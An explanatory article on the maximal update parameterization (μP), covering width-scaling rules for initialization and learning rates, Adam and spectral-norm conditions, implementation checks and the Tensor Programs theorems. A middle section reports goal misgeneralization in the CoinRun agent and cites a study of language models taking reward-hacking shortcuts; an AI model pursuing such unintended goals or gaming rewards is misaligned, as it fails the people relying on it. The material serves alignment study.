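# Maximal Update Parameterization and Whether Learned Features Stay Consistent Across Network Width and Depth

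## What changes when a neural network is made wider or deeper?

The maximal update parameterization (μP) is a set of rules for setting up and training neural networks of different sizes. Yang and Hu (2020) proposed it in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. Under these rules, each layer changes by about the same amount during training, however many units it has. Developers mainly use μP to save money by searching for good training settings on a small model and copying them to a large one, on which the search would cost far too much.

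The same property matters to AI safety because researchers would like to know what goals a large model will have before anyone trains it. Small models take less compute to study, and if networks of every size learn in the same way, perhaps researchers can predict what large models will do by studying small ones.

### Layers, width, depth and training

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. In the simplest kind, the multilayer perceptron, each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. The last layer produces logits, which are raw scores for the possible answers.

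Width, written n, is the number of units in a layer, so the weight matrix between two hidden layers has n × n entries. Depth, written L, is the number of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, width is the dimension of the residual stream and depth is the number of blocks. The residual stream is a list of numbers to which each block adds its output.

Training starts from random weights, the initialization. At every training step the algorithm measures the network's error (the loss) on a batch of examples and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

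θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ is all the weights together, ∇L is the slope of the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the shift. The training horizon, T, is the total number of steps. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate and batch size. A parameterization is a rule for how the initialization, the learning rates and any fixed multipliers should change as the network grows.

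Most people use the standard parameterization (SP), the default in common software. Each unit sums n terms, and when the terms have random signs they mostly cancel, so the sum grows like √n rather than n. SP therefore gives the initial weights a typical size of 1/√n, which keeps the activations at a steady size at any width. It then applies a single learning rate to every layer, and it stops working well once the first training step changes the weights.

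### Why a learning rate tuned at one width fails at another

In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained perceptrons with two hidden layers on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, at widths from 256 to 8,192. Under SP, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten across that range. At the rate that worked best for the narrowest network, the widest performed very badly and nearly failed to train.

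They explain the failure with a network small enough to work through by hand. It has one number as input, one as output, n hidden units and no nonlinearity, so that f(x) = (V·U)x, where U and V are lists of n weights. Under SP the entries of U have typical size 1 and those of V have typical size 1/√n. The signs are random, the terms of V·U mostly cancel, and the output starts at a moderate size at any width. Now take one training step with learning rate 1. The new weights are V + θU and U + θV, where θ is here a single number of moderate size that depends on the example and the loss. The output becomes

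f(x) = (V·U + θ U·U + θ V·V + θ² U·V)x

The trouble comes from U·U, which is a sum of n squares, where n is the width. Squares don't cancel, so the sum is about n. One step therefore moves the output by roughly 256θ at width 256 and 8,192θ at width 8,192.

Microsoft Research's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning* gives the general reason. Random initial weights are unrelated to the activations they multiply, but the training algorithm computes each update from those activations. The product of an update and its input is therefore about √n times larger than it would be if the two were unrelated. Weight-input alignment is the degree to which a weight matrix or its update points along its inputs, and much of the later theory depends on it.

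Dividing the learning rate by n keeps the output from growing with width, but the other layer, U, then learns too slowly. Each entry of U moves by about θ/n^1.5 in a step. If θ is near 1, that is about 1/4,000 at width 256 and 1/740,000 at width 8,192. *Tensor Programs V* reports the same imbalance in transformers under SP. After one step, the logits grow with width, while the word embeddings (the numbers that stand for each word) move by an amount that doesn't depend on width. A learning rate low enough for the logits therefore leaves the embeddings of a wide model almost untrained. Because no single rate suits every layer, μP gives each kind of layer its own learning rate and initialization.

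### Infinitely wide networks, with and without feature learning

Theorists study these effects by asking what happens as the width n goes to infinity with everything else fixed. The training behavior that a family of networks approaches is called its infinite-width limit. This limit is useful because large systems are often simpler to describe, as when engineers treat water as a continuous fluid and ignore its molecules. The parameterization determines which of two very different kinds of limit the networks approach.

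In the kernel regime the hidden activations barely move during training. Each weight shifts by a vanishing amount, yet there are so many weights that the shifts add up to a real change in the output. The network then behaves like its own linear approximation around the starting point:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The gradients ∇f(x; θ₀) act as fixed features, and training only finds weights for them. Mathematicians understand such models very well. Their weakness is that the random initialization determines the features.

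Feature learning is the alternative. Definitions vary, but *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) notes that all require at least that the hidden activations for a given input change from their initial values. Yang and Hu showed the difference in Word2Vec, an early method for learning word embeddings. In the kernel limit, the embeddings of American cities and states were mixed together essentially at random. With feature learning, a network of width 64 partly separated the cities from the states, and an infinitely wide network separated them more cleanly.

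The kernel regime depends on how a network's output is scaled, not on width alone. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) named this regime "lazy training" and showed that almost any model can enter it if its output starts near zero and is scaled up by a large enough multiplier. Tiny weight changes then alter the output enough to fit the data. Simon and colleagues reproduce one of the experiments, in which a network of 200 hidden units learns to imitate a network of three. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the three directions that mattered. With a multiplier of 30, the loss still fell but the weights hardly moved. Chizat and colleagues also found that image-recognition networks did worse when trained lazily, so lazy training probably doesn't explain the success of deep learning.

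The multiplier also gives a short derivation of μP. In *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024) multiply the output of a width-n network by a number α. To keep training stable, the learning rate must scale as 1/α², and each step then changes the hidden units by an amount proportional to 1/(α√n). With α fixed at 1, this change vanishes as the network widens, which is the kernel limit, whereas setting α to 1/√n keeps the change the same at every width, which is μP. When Atanasov and colleagues widened the same 64-channel image network under both rules, it got worse under the kernel rule and better under μP.

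On the classical account, SP belongs with the kernel rule. Yang and Hu proved that training under SP is stable only at learning rates of order 1/n at most, and that at this rate an infinitely wide network learns no features. Yet large networks trained under SP do learn features. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) traced the discrepancy to the loss function. Classifiers and language models normally use cross-entropy loss, which first converts the logits into probabilities. Probabilities stay between 0 and 1 however large the logits become, so the logits can grow without limit while the activations and gradients stay stable. With squared error, an output that is too large produces a correction that is too large, and training diverges. Under cross-entropy, SP remains stable up to learning rates of order 1/√n,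 and at that rate the hidden layers keep learning features at any width.

So wide networks under SP do still learn. The best learning rate still changes with width, but more slowly than the older theory implied. Between widths 256 and 8,192, a 1/n rule would cut the rate by a factor of 32 and a 1/√n rule by a factor of about 6. *Tensor Programs V* reports a tenfold shift, which lies between the two.

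Real networks have finite width, and they differ from the infinite-width limit in two ways. The first is finite-width variance, the variation among networks of the same width caused by their different random initial weights. Averaging the outputs of many such networks removes it. The second is finite-width bias, the systematic gap between narrow and infinitely wide networks that remains after averaging.

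Depth raises a similar problem. Every block of a transformer adds to the residual stream, so the total grows with the number of blocks, L, unless each contribution shrinks. Theorists have studied multiplying each contribution by 1/L, which makes the stream change smoothly from block to block, and by 1/√L, which makes it change like a random walk. According to Simon and colleagues, transformers in these two large-depth limits reach qualitatively different solutions, and it is not yet clear which limit matters more.

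### Training data that fits more than one goal

A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit those examples in many ways. Its inductive bias is the training setup's tendency to produce some of these fitting functions rather than others. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, show this with curve fitting. Their example is a sum of polynomials with more coefficients than data points, so infinitely many curves pass through every point. Gradient descent, started from zero, finds the curve with the smallest coefficients, and with the usual scaling of the polynomials this favors curves of low degree. Rescaling the polynomials makes this bias stronger or weaker, although the available curves stay the same.

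A different preference changes how a curve wiggles between the points, and in an agent that acts, it can change the goal. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). The agent started at the left and had to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skillfully as before.

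The reward was correct throughout. "Get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same points in every training level, so the training data could not favor either one. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue something other than the intended objective. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning. Two settings of a network's weights can both do well on the training data but disagree on new data, and which of them training produces depends on inductive bias and on chance, such as the random initialization. The paper's definition concerns only behavior, so a learned goal in this sense is the objective that a model's behavior pursues where the candidate objectives conflict, whether or not the model wants anything. A conflict test is an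 input on which the candidates conflict, such as a level with the coin moved.

In the CoinRun study, even agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end of a level collected it somewhat more often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have. At least two wrong goals, "go right" and "go to the wall", fitted the training levels equally well. To separate them, the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, and it kept going right in all 114 cases. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, assigned its highest value to standing just in front of the wall. Two parts of one system had learned different rules from the same levels, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that two networks of different sizes must agree.

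In another test, the team trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in the training had made color more important than shape.

More varied data can settle such ambiguities. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. But someone has to notice the ambiguity first, and no one can list all the rules that fit the training data when it covers a large part of the internet. A preview from a small model, which takes little compute, would therefore be very valuable.

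μP bears on inductive bias, one of the two things that Shah and colleagues hold responsible for the outcome. The student network with 200 units found different solutions when only its output multiplier changed, so a rule for scaling networks up is partly a rule about which solutions they prefer. If a small and a large network learn their features in different regimes, there is little reason to expect them to resolve an ambiguity alike. μP removes that particular difference. Many theorists go further and regard practical networks as rough, noisy approximations to an infinitely large one, much as a weather model approximates the atmosphere on a grid. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis, and they say that nobody has yet proved it or even made it precise. If it holds, a small model is a coarser version of the large one, and its choice of goal ought to carry some information.

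Hyperparameter transfer, the practice of tuning a small proxy model and using its settings on a large target model, works even though the two models compute different functions. *Tensor Programs V* points out that the functions must differ, since otherwise there would be no reason to train the target. The best learning rate settles at a modest width, while the function keeps changing well beyond it. There is also early evidence that behavior depends on more than size. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) gave language models a multiple-choice version of the CoinRun problem and found that scale alone did not determine which models took the shortcut. It remains an open question whether a choice like "coin or right-hand end" settles at a modest width, as the best learning rate does, or keeps changing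 at larger widths, like the finer details of the function. A small model's goal could predict a large one's only if the choice settles at a modest width.

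## How does the maximal update parameterization keep updates the same size at every width?

μP starts from a requirement on the activations and works backward to the weights. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, state the requirement in two parts. At any width, each hidden activation should have a typical size of about 1, and one training step should change it by an amount that doesn't depend on width. Theorists write both conditions as Θ(1), where Θ(·) means "grows in proportion to", ignoring constants. If the changes grew with width, training would blow up in a wide enough network. If they shrank, the hidden layers of a very wide network would stay close to their random starting point.

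SP satisfies the condition on starting sizes but doesn't account for the one on changes. To satisfy both, we need to know how fast different kinds of sums grow with width.

### Random sums and aligned sums

A unit in a hidden layer adds up n products, each a weight times an incoming activation. If every product has size 1 and the signs are random, the sum has a size of about √n, which is 16 at width 256 and 64 at width 4,096. If all the signs agree, the sum has size n, which is 256 at the first width and 4,096 at the second.

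Initial weights give random sums and updates give aligned ones, as the formula for the gradient shows. Let h be the list of activations entering a layer, and let g be the slope of the loss with respect to each of the layer's outputs. On a single training example, gradient descent changes the weight from unit j to unit i by −η gᵢhⱼ, so the activations themselves appear in the update. When the same example comes through again, output i changes by

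(ΔW h)ᵢ = −η gᵢ (h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²)

The squares can't cancel, so the bracket is about n.

Real training averages the update over a batch of examples, and an update computed from one example may not align with the activations of another. Yang and colleagues tested how much this matters in perceptrons with hidden layers of 300 units, using CIFAR-10 images. They measured the stable rank of the updates, which is roughly the number of directions in which a matrix acts strongly. Even for large batches, the stable rank stayed below 10 out of a possible 300, and the updates still largely aligned with the incoming activations.

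The μP derivation assumes full alignment, meaning these sums grow as n. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, point out that alignment in real networks usually stays well below this level. Full alignment is therefore best understood as the worst case the rules must handle.

### The rules for plain gradient descent

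Kalra and Barkeshli work through the smallest network that contains every kind of layer:

h = Ux,  z = Wh,  f = Vz

The input matrix U turns a fixed number of inputs into n activations, the hidden matrix W turns those into n new activations, and the output matrix V turns these into a fixed number of outputs. The network leaves out nonlinear functions because the usual ones act on each unit separately and change only the constants.

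Each entry of h sums a fixed number of terms, so the entries of U can start at size 1 at every width. Each entry of z sums n random terms, so the entries of W need to start at size 1/√n, or variance 1/n. SP uses the same starting sizes.

μP departs from SP at the output layer, V. Entries of size 1/√n are small enough to keep the output from growing with n at initialization, but training requires smaller ones. The gradient reaches z through V, so the first step moves z in a direction that lines up with V. The change in the output then includes V·Δz, a sum of n aligned terms. If the entries of Δz have size 1, the entries of V must have size 1/n (variance 1/n²) to keep this sum from growing with n.

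A side effect is that the untrained network's output is a sum of n random terms of size 1/n, so it has size 1/√n and shrinks toward zero as the network widens. A narrow proxy therefore starts with a larger random output than the wide target. *Tensor Programs V* recommends initializing the output weights to zero, which removes the mismatch and did no harm in the paper's experiments.

Each learning rate depends on how large the update should be relative to the gradient. Updating U changes h by a sum of a fixed number of terms, so the entries of ΔU should have size 1. For W and V, the sums have n aligned terms, so the entries of ΔW and ΔV should have size 1/n.

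The gradient for V is the activation z times the slope of the loss, so its entries have size 1, and the learning rate must shrink them by a factor of n. The gradient for W has passed back through V and already has entries of size 1/n, so a constant rate is right. The gradient for U has also passed back through W, which leaves its size at 1/n. Its entries need to be n times larger, so the input layer's rate has to grow with width. With η as the single rate that a developer tunes, the three rates are

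input: ηn,  hidden: η,  output: η/n

These rules repair the two-layer example in which SP failed. After one step under μP, that network computes

f(x) = (V·U + (θ/n) U·U + θn V·V + θ² U·V)x

The sum U·U is still about n, but the output layer's smaller rate now divides it by n. V·V is about 1/n, and the input layer's larger rate multiplies it by n, so each of the two terms is about θ at any width.

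### The rules for Adam

Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, whether its gradient is large or small. This shortens the derivation because each layer's learning rate equals the update size required for that layer, which is constant for the input layer and 1/n for the hidden and output layers.

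If a hidden unit's inputs all have size 1 and Adam uses a learning rate of 0.001, then in the aligned case one step at width 256 moves the unit's activation by 256 × 0.001, or about 0.26. At width 4,096, the same step moves it by about 4.1, several times the activation's normal size. Multiplying the learning rate by 256/4,096 reduces it to 0.0000625 and brings the movement back to about 0.26.

The embeddings don't need this correction. An embedding layer looks up one list of numbers for each word and doesn't sum over the width, so a step at rate 0.001 moves each number by 0.001 in both networks. The wide network would learn its embeddings sixteen times more slowly at the reduced rate.

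Transformers also need rules for LayerNorm and attention. LayerNorm rescales the activations to a standard size and then multiplies each one by a learned factor. Each factor acts on only one activation, so the learning rate for these factors stays constant as width grows. Attention scores how relevant one word is to another by taking the dot product of two lists of d numbers, a query and a key. In an untrained model the query and key are unrelated, so the score grows as √d, and the original transformer divides by √d. Training makes them correlated, and the score can then grow as d, so μP divides by d. Kalra and Barkeshli note that neither divisor is exactly right throughout training, because the correlation changes, but no score can grow faster than d.

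The table lists the rules for Adam beside two versions of SP. *Tensor Programs V* uses one fixed learning rate for all layers, while Kalra and Barkeshli divide this rate by n in every layer. Each entry gives only the dependence on width, and a tuned constant multiplies it.

| Setting | SP, fixed rate | SP, rate divided by n | μP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding learning rate | 1 | 1/n | 1 |
| Hidden learning rate | 1 | 1/n | 1/n |
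| Output learning rate | 1 | 1/n | 1/n |
| LayerNorm learning rate | 1 | 1/n | 1 |
| Embedding initial variance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden initial variance | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n |
| Output initial variance | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Attention scale | 1/√d | 1/√d | 1/d |

A weight matrix's place in the table depends on which of its dimensions grow with the model. In a transformer, both dimensions grow for the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, so these count as hidden. The same is true of both matrices in the small perceptron inside each block, even though they act as that perceptron's input and output layers. The model's only output layer is the one that turns the last activations into a score for each word in the vocabulary, because the vocabulary's size stays fixed.

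Developers rarely use n itself. *Tensor Programs V* replaces it with n/n₀, where n₀ is a base width at which μP and SP coincide. A team with a good SP model at width 256 can choose n₀ = 256, keep that model unchanged, and apply the μP rules only when it changes the width.

Adam's small constant ε, which prevents division by zero, also has to shrink with width. Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *GQA-μP* that the gradients of hidden weights shrink as 1/n, so in a wide enough network a fixed ε becomes larger than the gradients. Adam's steps then get smaller with width, and the hidden layers learn more slowly even though the learning rate is correct. Scaling ε as 1/n prevents this.

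### Why published μP tables look different

When the tables in two μP papers disagree, usually both are right. For example, one may give the output layer an initial variance of 1/n² and the other a variance of 1.

Yang and Hu describe a parameterization by two exponents for each layer, a and b, and one exponent, c, shared by all layers. The network multiplies by W = n⁻ᵃw, where w is the matrix that the optimizer adjusts. The entries of w start with variance n⁻²ᵇ, and the learning rate is ηn⁻ᶜ. SP for plain gradient descent has c = 0 and a = 0 in every layer, with b = 0 for the input layer and b = 1/2 for the rest. Kalra and Barkeshli give each layer its own c and add a fourth exponent for weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The common implementation of AdamW multiplies weight decay by the learning rate, so in layers where μP divides the learning rate by n, the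 weight decay setting must be multiplied by n to keep the same effect.

The exponents overlap. At the start of training only a + b matters, because the entries of W have size n⁻ᵃ⁻ᵇ. Under Adam, a step changes the entries of W by about ηn⁻ᵃ⁻ᶜ, so only a + c matters there. Adding some number to a and subtracting it from both b and c leaves training unchanged. Here are three versions of the output layer under Adam that train identically:

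| Fixed multiplier | Initial variance | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n² | 1/n |
| 1/√n | 1/n | 1/√n |
| 1/n | 1 | 1 |

With plain gradient descent, one subtracts twice the number from c because the multiplier affects each step twice, once through the gradient and once when the network uses the new weight.

The choice among equivalent versions is a matter of convenience. For example, many language models use a single matrix both to read words in and to score them at the output. The top row of the table doesn't allow this, because the shared matrix would need a variance of both 1 and 1/n². The bottom row gives the output the same variance and learning rate as the embeddings, and a fixed multiplier scales the output down instead. The versions can stop being equivalent when another part of the software acts on the raw gradients, as Adam's ε does, because moving a multiplier changes the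 gradients' size.

### One condition on the size of a matrix

Yang and colleagues replace the separate rules for the three kinds of layer with a single rule about matrices. The spectral norm of a matrix, written ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. For a layer with "fan-in" incoming and "fan-out" outgoing units, the condition is

‖W‖ = Θ(√(fan-out/fan-in))  and  ‖ΔW‖ = Θ(√(fan-out/fan-in))

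A vector with k entries of size 1 has length √k, so a layer that turns fan-in such entries into fan-out such entries must stretch its input by √(fan-out/fan-in). Updates point along their inputs, so they stretch those inputs by roughly the largest factor they can. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures vectors by the typical size of an entry rather than by length, which simplifies the condition to every weight matrix and every update having norm Θ(1) at fixed depth.

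The table for Adam follows from the allowed norms. For a hidden layer, the allowed norm is 1. A random n × n matrix with entries of size σ has a spectral norm of about 2σ√n, so σ must scale as 1/√n. An aligned update with entries of size η has a norm of about ηn, so η must scale as 1/n. For a single output, the allowed norm is 1/√n. A row of n entries of size s has norm s√n, so s must scale as 1/n for both the starting weights and the update. SP starts that row with a norm of about 1, which is too large by a factor of √n.

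Measuring updates by spectral norm also explains how a wide network can learn features while its individual weights barely change. At width 4,096, a hidden weight starts with a size of about 1/64, and a correct update changes it by about 1/4,096, or less than 2% of its size. The starting matrix spreads its strength over thousands of directions, while the update concentrates its strength in the few that the activations use, so both matrices have a spectral norm of order 1. In the kernel regime, where features stay fixed, the update's spectral norm vanishes as width grows. Yang and colleagues trained perceptrons of many widths and found that the relative change in spectral norm held steady under μP and fell with width under the kernel rule.

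It also explains why some optimizers work better than others as width grows. Several of them, such as LARS, rescale each update so that its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) matches that of the weights. For a hidden matrix, the weights have a Frobenius norm of about √n, while a correct update has one of only about 1, so these optimizers make updates too large by a factor of √n. Adam at a fixed learning rate makes them too large by a factor of n. *Tensor Programs V* suggests that this may partly explain why OpenAI had to lower the learning rate as its GPT-3 models grew, while Google trained its T5 models, from 220 million to 11 billion parameters, with one set of hyperparameters. OpenAI used Adam, and Google used an optimizer that rescales updates.

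The condition also gives rules for new optimizers. Zheng and colleagues apply it to nine, including Muon-Kimi, which developers have used on models with up to a trillion parameters. Its update to an n × n matrix stretches every direction equally, by 0.2η√n. To keep this amount constant as n grows, the learning rate η must fall as 1/√n. Going from width 256 to 4,096 therefore means dividing the learning rate by 4, whereas for Adam's hidden layers it must be divided by 16.

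The word "maximal" in μP's name refers to the largest scaling with width that keeps training stable. Yang and colleagues prove that training blows up in wide networks if any of these norms grows faster with width than the condition allows.

### Checking an implementation

A large codebase sets learning rates and initial weights in many places, so it is easy to get one wrong. The model still trains, so the mistake may go unnoticed until the team has paid for a large run. *Tensor Programs V* proposes a test called the coordinate check. The developer builds the same model at several widths, trains each for a few steps, and records how far the activations in each layer have moved from their starting values. The developer then plots the typical movement against width, and every line should be flat if the learning rates and initial weights are set correctly.

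The slope of a line that should be flat often identifies the mistake. Between widths 256 and 4,096, forgetting to scale the Adam rate of the hidden layers makes the movement of the hidden activations rise about sixteenfold. Dividing every rate by n makes the movement of the embeddings fall by the same factor. Leaving the output variance at 1/n makes the movement of the logits rise by up to a factor of four. *Tensor Programs V* reports results from this check over four steps of Adam. In SP transformers, the lines for the logits and attention scores rose with width. Under μP, both were flat, as was the line for the embeddings.

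The same paper describes another test that takes little compute. Under μP with fixed hyperparameters, a wider model should fit the training data at least as well as a narrower one at every point in training. This held almost throughout training for a four-layer GPT-3-style model at widths from 256 to 32,768. If a wide model falls behind a narrow one early in a run, the implementation probably has a bug.

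A model can pass the coordinate check and still be wrong. Chickering and colleagues found a case in grouped-query attention, a memory-saving design in which several queries share one set of keys and values. They varied the amount of sharing rather than the width. Ordinary μP passed the check, yet the best learning rate shifted. The reason is that a layer's activations change for two reasons:

Δz = ΔW h + W Δh (plus a smaller-order or similar-sized term, ΔW Δh)

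If the layer's own update ΔW is too small, the term W Δh can hide it, because Δh carries correctly sized changes from earlier layers. Plotting the spectral norm of ΔW itself exposed the error. This check takes more computation, but it tests each layer's update separately.

### Unit-scaled μP

μP controls how sizes change with width and says nothing about what the sizes are. A network whose activations equal 1,000 at every width satisfies Θ(1) as well as one whose activations equal 1. This matters because computers store numbers with limited range. Training runs faster with 8-bit numbers, known as FP8, but their range is so narrow that very large or very small values are lost. *Tensor Programs V* ran into trouble even with 16 bits: a μP version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters diverged so often that the team switched to 32.

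Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues (2024), in *u-μP*, combine μP with unit scaling, in which all weights, activations and gradients start with a variance of about 1. To do this, they move factors between a layer's multiplier, initial variance and learning rate. For a hidden layer under Adam, these are normally 1, 1/n and 1/n. They change them to 1/√n, 1 and 1/√n, which trains identically but keeps the stored weights at a convenient size. They trained models of about 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters this way, with roughly 70% of the matrix multiplication inside the transformer blocks in FP8, and found no significant loss of quality.

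Blake and colleagues' scheme also makes tuning easier by dropping the base width and the adjustable scale of the initial weights. The relative size of an update depends on the ratio of the learning rate to the initial scale, so when both were adjustable, changing one shifted the best value of the other. In their small-scale experiments, a search over the learning rate alone, with every other setting left at 1, came close to the best loss in nine training runs. Searches under ordinary μP typically take a few hundred runs.

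In one change, Blake and colleagues depart from μP by scaling the embedding learning rate as 1/√n, where the derivation gives a constant. With the constant rate, the benefit of extra width shrank as models got wider, and a model of width 2,048 under the new rule matched one of width 4,096 under the old. They offer no theoretical reason for the new rule. Kalra and Barkeshli, who find that the embedding rate accounts for most of μP's advantage over SP, keep it constant. The best exponent for the embedding rate is still unsettled, and the argument for a constant rate, that an embedding sums nothing over the width, may leave out something that matters in real training.

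## What do the Tensor Programs theorems prove, and under which assumptions?

The derivation of μP estimates the size of each sum in a single training step. Such estimates become hard to trust over later steps, because the weights, activations and gradients come to depend on one another. Tensor Programs, a series of papers that Greg Yang began in 2019, replaces them with theorems about the limit of a whole training run as width goes to infinity.

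### Writing a training run as a program

A tensor program is a list of instructions for computing with vectors of length n, the width. It starts from the random initial weights and the training examples. Yang and Hu allow three instructions:

- Multiply a vector by one of the initial n × n weight matrices, or by its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped).
- Apply a function to each coordinate separately, as a network's nonlinearity does.
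- Average over the coordinates to get a single number, such as the network's output.

These clearly cover a forward pass, and the backward pass that computes gradients uses the same matrices transposed. It is less obvious that they cover training, which changes every entry of the hidden matrices. As before, let h be the activations entering a hidden layer and g the gradient at its outputs, here multiplied by n so that its entries have size 1. When new activations h′ arrive, the weight change from one step of gradient descent under μP contributes

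ΔW h′ = −η g · (h·h′)/n

The last factor is an average over coordinates, and the rest rescales g. The program therefore needs to store only the initial matrix and earlier vectors, never a trained matrix.

### The Master Theorem

The main result of the series is that, in a very wide network, the coordinates of each vector behave like independent draws from one distribution. Write Zʰ for a random variable with the distribution of h's coordinates. For any reasonably smooth function ψ,

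(1/n) Σᵢ ψ(hᵢ, gᵢ) → E[ψ(Zʰ, Zᵍ)]

with probability 1 as n grows, and the same holds for any fixed number of vectors. The left side is an average over the units of a real network, and the right side is an expected value that someone can in principle calculate without training anything. Averages that varied with the random seed become fixed numbers.

Each type of instruction has its own rule for finding these distributions. Applying a function to a vector corresponds to applying it to the random variable, and taking an average corresponds to taking an expected value. Matrix multiplication is harder. If the entries of W are independent with variance 1/n and the program never uses the transpose, each coordinate of Wh is a sum of many small independent terms, so it has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. But training does use the transpose, because the backward pass multiplies gradients by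 the transpose of the matrix that the forward pass applied to the activations.

Yang and Hu show what goes wrong by computing WWᵀg. Its coordinate i includes the term

gᵢ (Wᵢ₁² + Wᵢ₂² + … + Wᵢₙ²)

Each square averages 1/n, so the bracket is about 1 and a term of about gᵢ remains at any width. The Master Theorem adds a correction for such terms. If the backward pass used a fresh random matrix, these terms would vanish and the network would approach a different limit.

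### From untrained networks to a classification

The early papers applied this method to untrained networks. *Tensor Programs I* (Yang, 2019) proved that a wide random network of any standard architecture is a Gaussian process, meaning that its outputs on any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Previous proofs went layer by layer and assumed that each layer had its own random weights. That argument fails for a recurrent network, which uses the same matrix at every word. In Yang's example, a recurrent network produces seven outputs while reading one sentence and nine while reading another, and the theorem implies that all sixteen are jointly Gaussian in the limit. The second paper extended the method to matrix transposes and derived the neural tangent kernel, the function that governs training in the kernel regime, for the same range of architectures. The third stated the Master Theorem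 in roughly the form described above.

Yang and Hu proposed μP in the fourth paper. They expressed the entire training run as a Tensor Program, then classified every parameterization that the exponents a, b and c can describe. Some are unstable, because activations or outputs grow without limit as the network widens. Others are trivial, because the function doesn't change in any fixed number of training steps. They proved that each of the rest has an infinite-width limit that either learns features or is a kernel limit, but not both, a result they call the Dynamical Dichotomy.

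A single number r, computed from the exponents, determines which. During training, the last hidden layer's activations move by about n⁻ʳ. If r = 0, the movement doesn't depend on width. For SP with a learning rate of order 1/n, r is 1/2, so the movement is about 1/16 at width 256 and 1/64 at width 4,096. Whenever r is above zero, the output on an input x follows

f(t+1)(x) = f(t)(x) − η K(x, xₜ) ℓₜ

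where xₜ is the training example at step t and ℓₜ is the slope of the loss there. The kernel K fixes how far a step on one input moves the output on another, and it never changes during training.

Yang and Hu define the kernel regime by this equation, not by the absence of feature learning, so the dichotomy is not true by definition. Their proof requires the nonlinearity to be tanh or a smooth approximation of ReLU (the function that replaces negative numbers with zero). Some condition of this kind is necessary because a linear network with one hidden layer, trained only in its first layer, learns features and also obeys a kernel equation. Yang and Hu also count a parameterization as unstable if its outputs grow with width. Haas and colleagues relaxed this requirement for cross-entropy loss.

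Several parameterizations have r = 0, but in most of them some layers keep their random initial weights in the limit. Yang and Hu prove that only μP and its equivalent forms are stable, update every weight matrix as much as stability allows, and let the initial output weights pass on changes in the features.

Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026), in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, proved that linear networks need the same scaling rules under predictive coding, a training method inspired by the brain, as under ordinary backpropagation. These rules are μP, also known as the mean-field parameterization.

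### The extension to Adam

Yang and Hu's theorems cover plain gradient descent but not Adam. On its first step, Adam roughly replaces each entry of the gradient with its sign. For a hidden weight matrix, each entry of the gradient on a batch is a sum of products, one per example, and the sign of that sum doesn't split into a factor for the row and a factor for the column. The calculation that kept trained matrices out of the program therefore doesn't work for Adam.

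Yang and Littwin (2023), in *Tensor Programs IVb*, solved this by adding an instruction called the nonlinear outer product, which fills an n × n matrix by applying a function to every pair of coordinates from two vectors. They proved a Master Theorem for the extended language and found the same dichotomy for every optimizer that processes gradients entry by entry. In the kernel limit, the function still evolves without feature learning, but it follows a nonlinear equation. They also proved the Adam rules that *Tensor Programs V* had derived informally, and gave the μP limit for any standard architecture, whereas Yang and Hu had treated only perceptrons. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) still relies on this version of the theorem.

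### Training as a moving cloud of neurons

The limit is easiest to picture with one hidden layer and a single number x as input. Under μP, the network computes

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(uᵢx)

where φ is the nonlinearity, and each uᵢ and vᵢ starts as an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Each neuron is then a point (u, v) on a plane, and the untrained network is a round cloud of n points. If χ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, a training step moves every point by the same rule:

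u → u − ηχx v φ′(ux)

v → v − ηχ φ(ux)

A neuron's movement depends on the other neurons only through χ, which depends on the network's output, an average over all the neurons. In an infinitely wide network, that average is deterministic, so each neuron moves independently of the others, and training amounts to moving a distribution of neurons over the plane.

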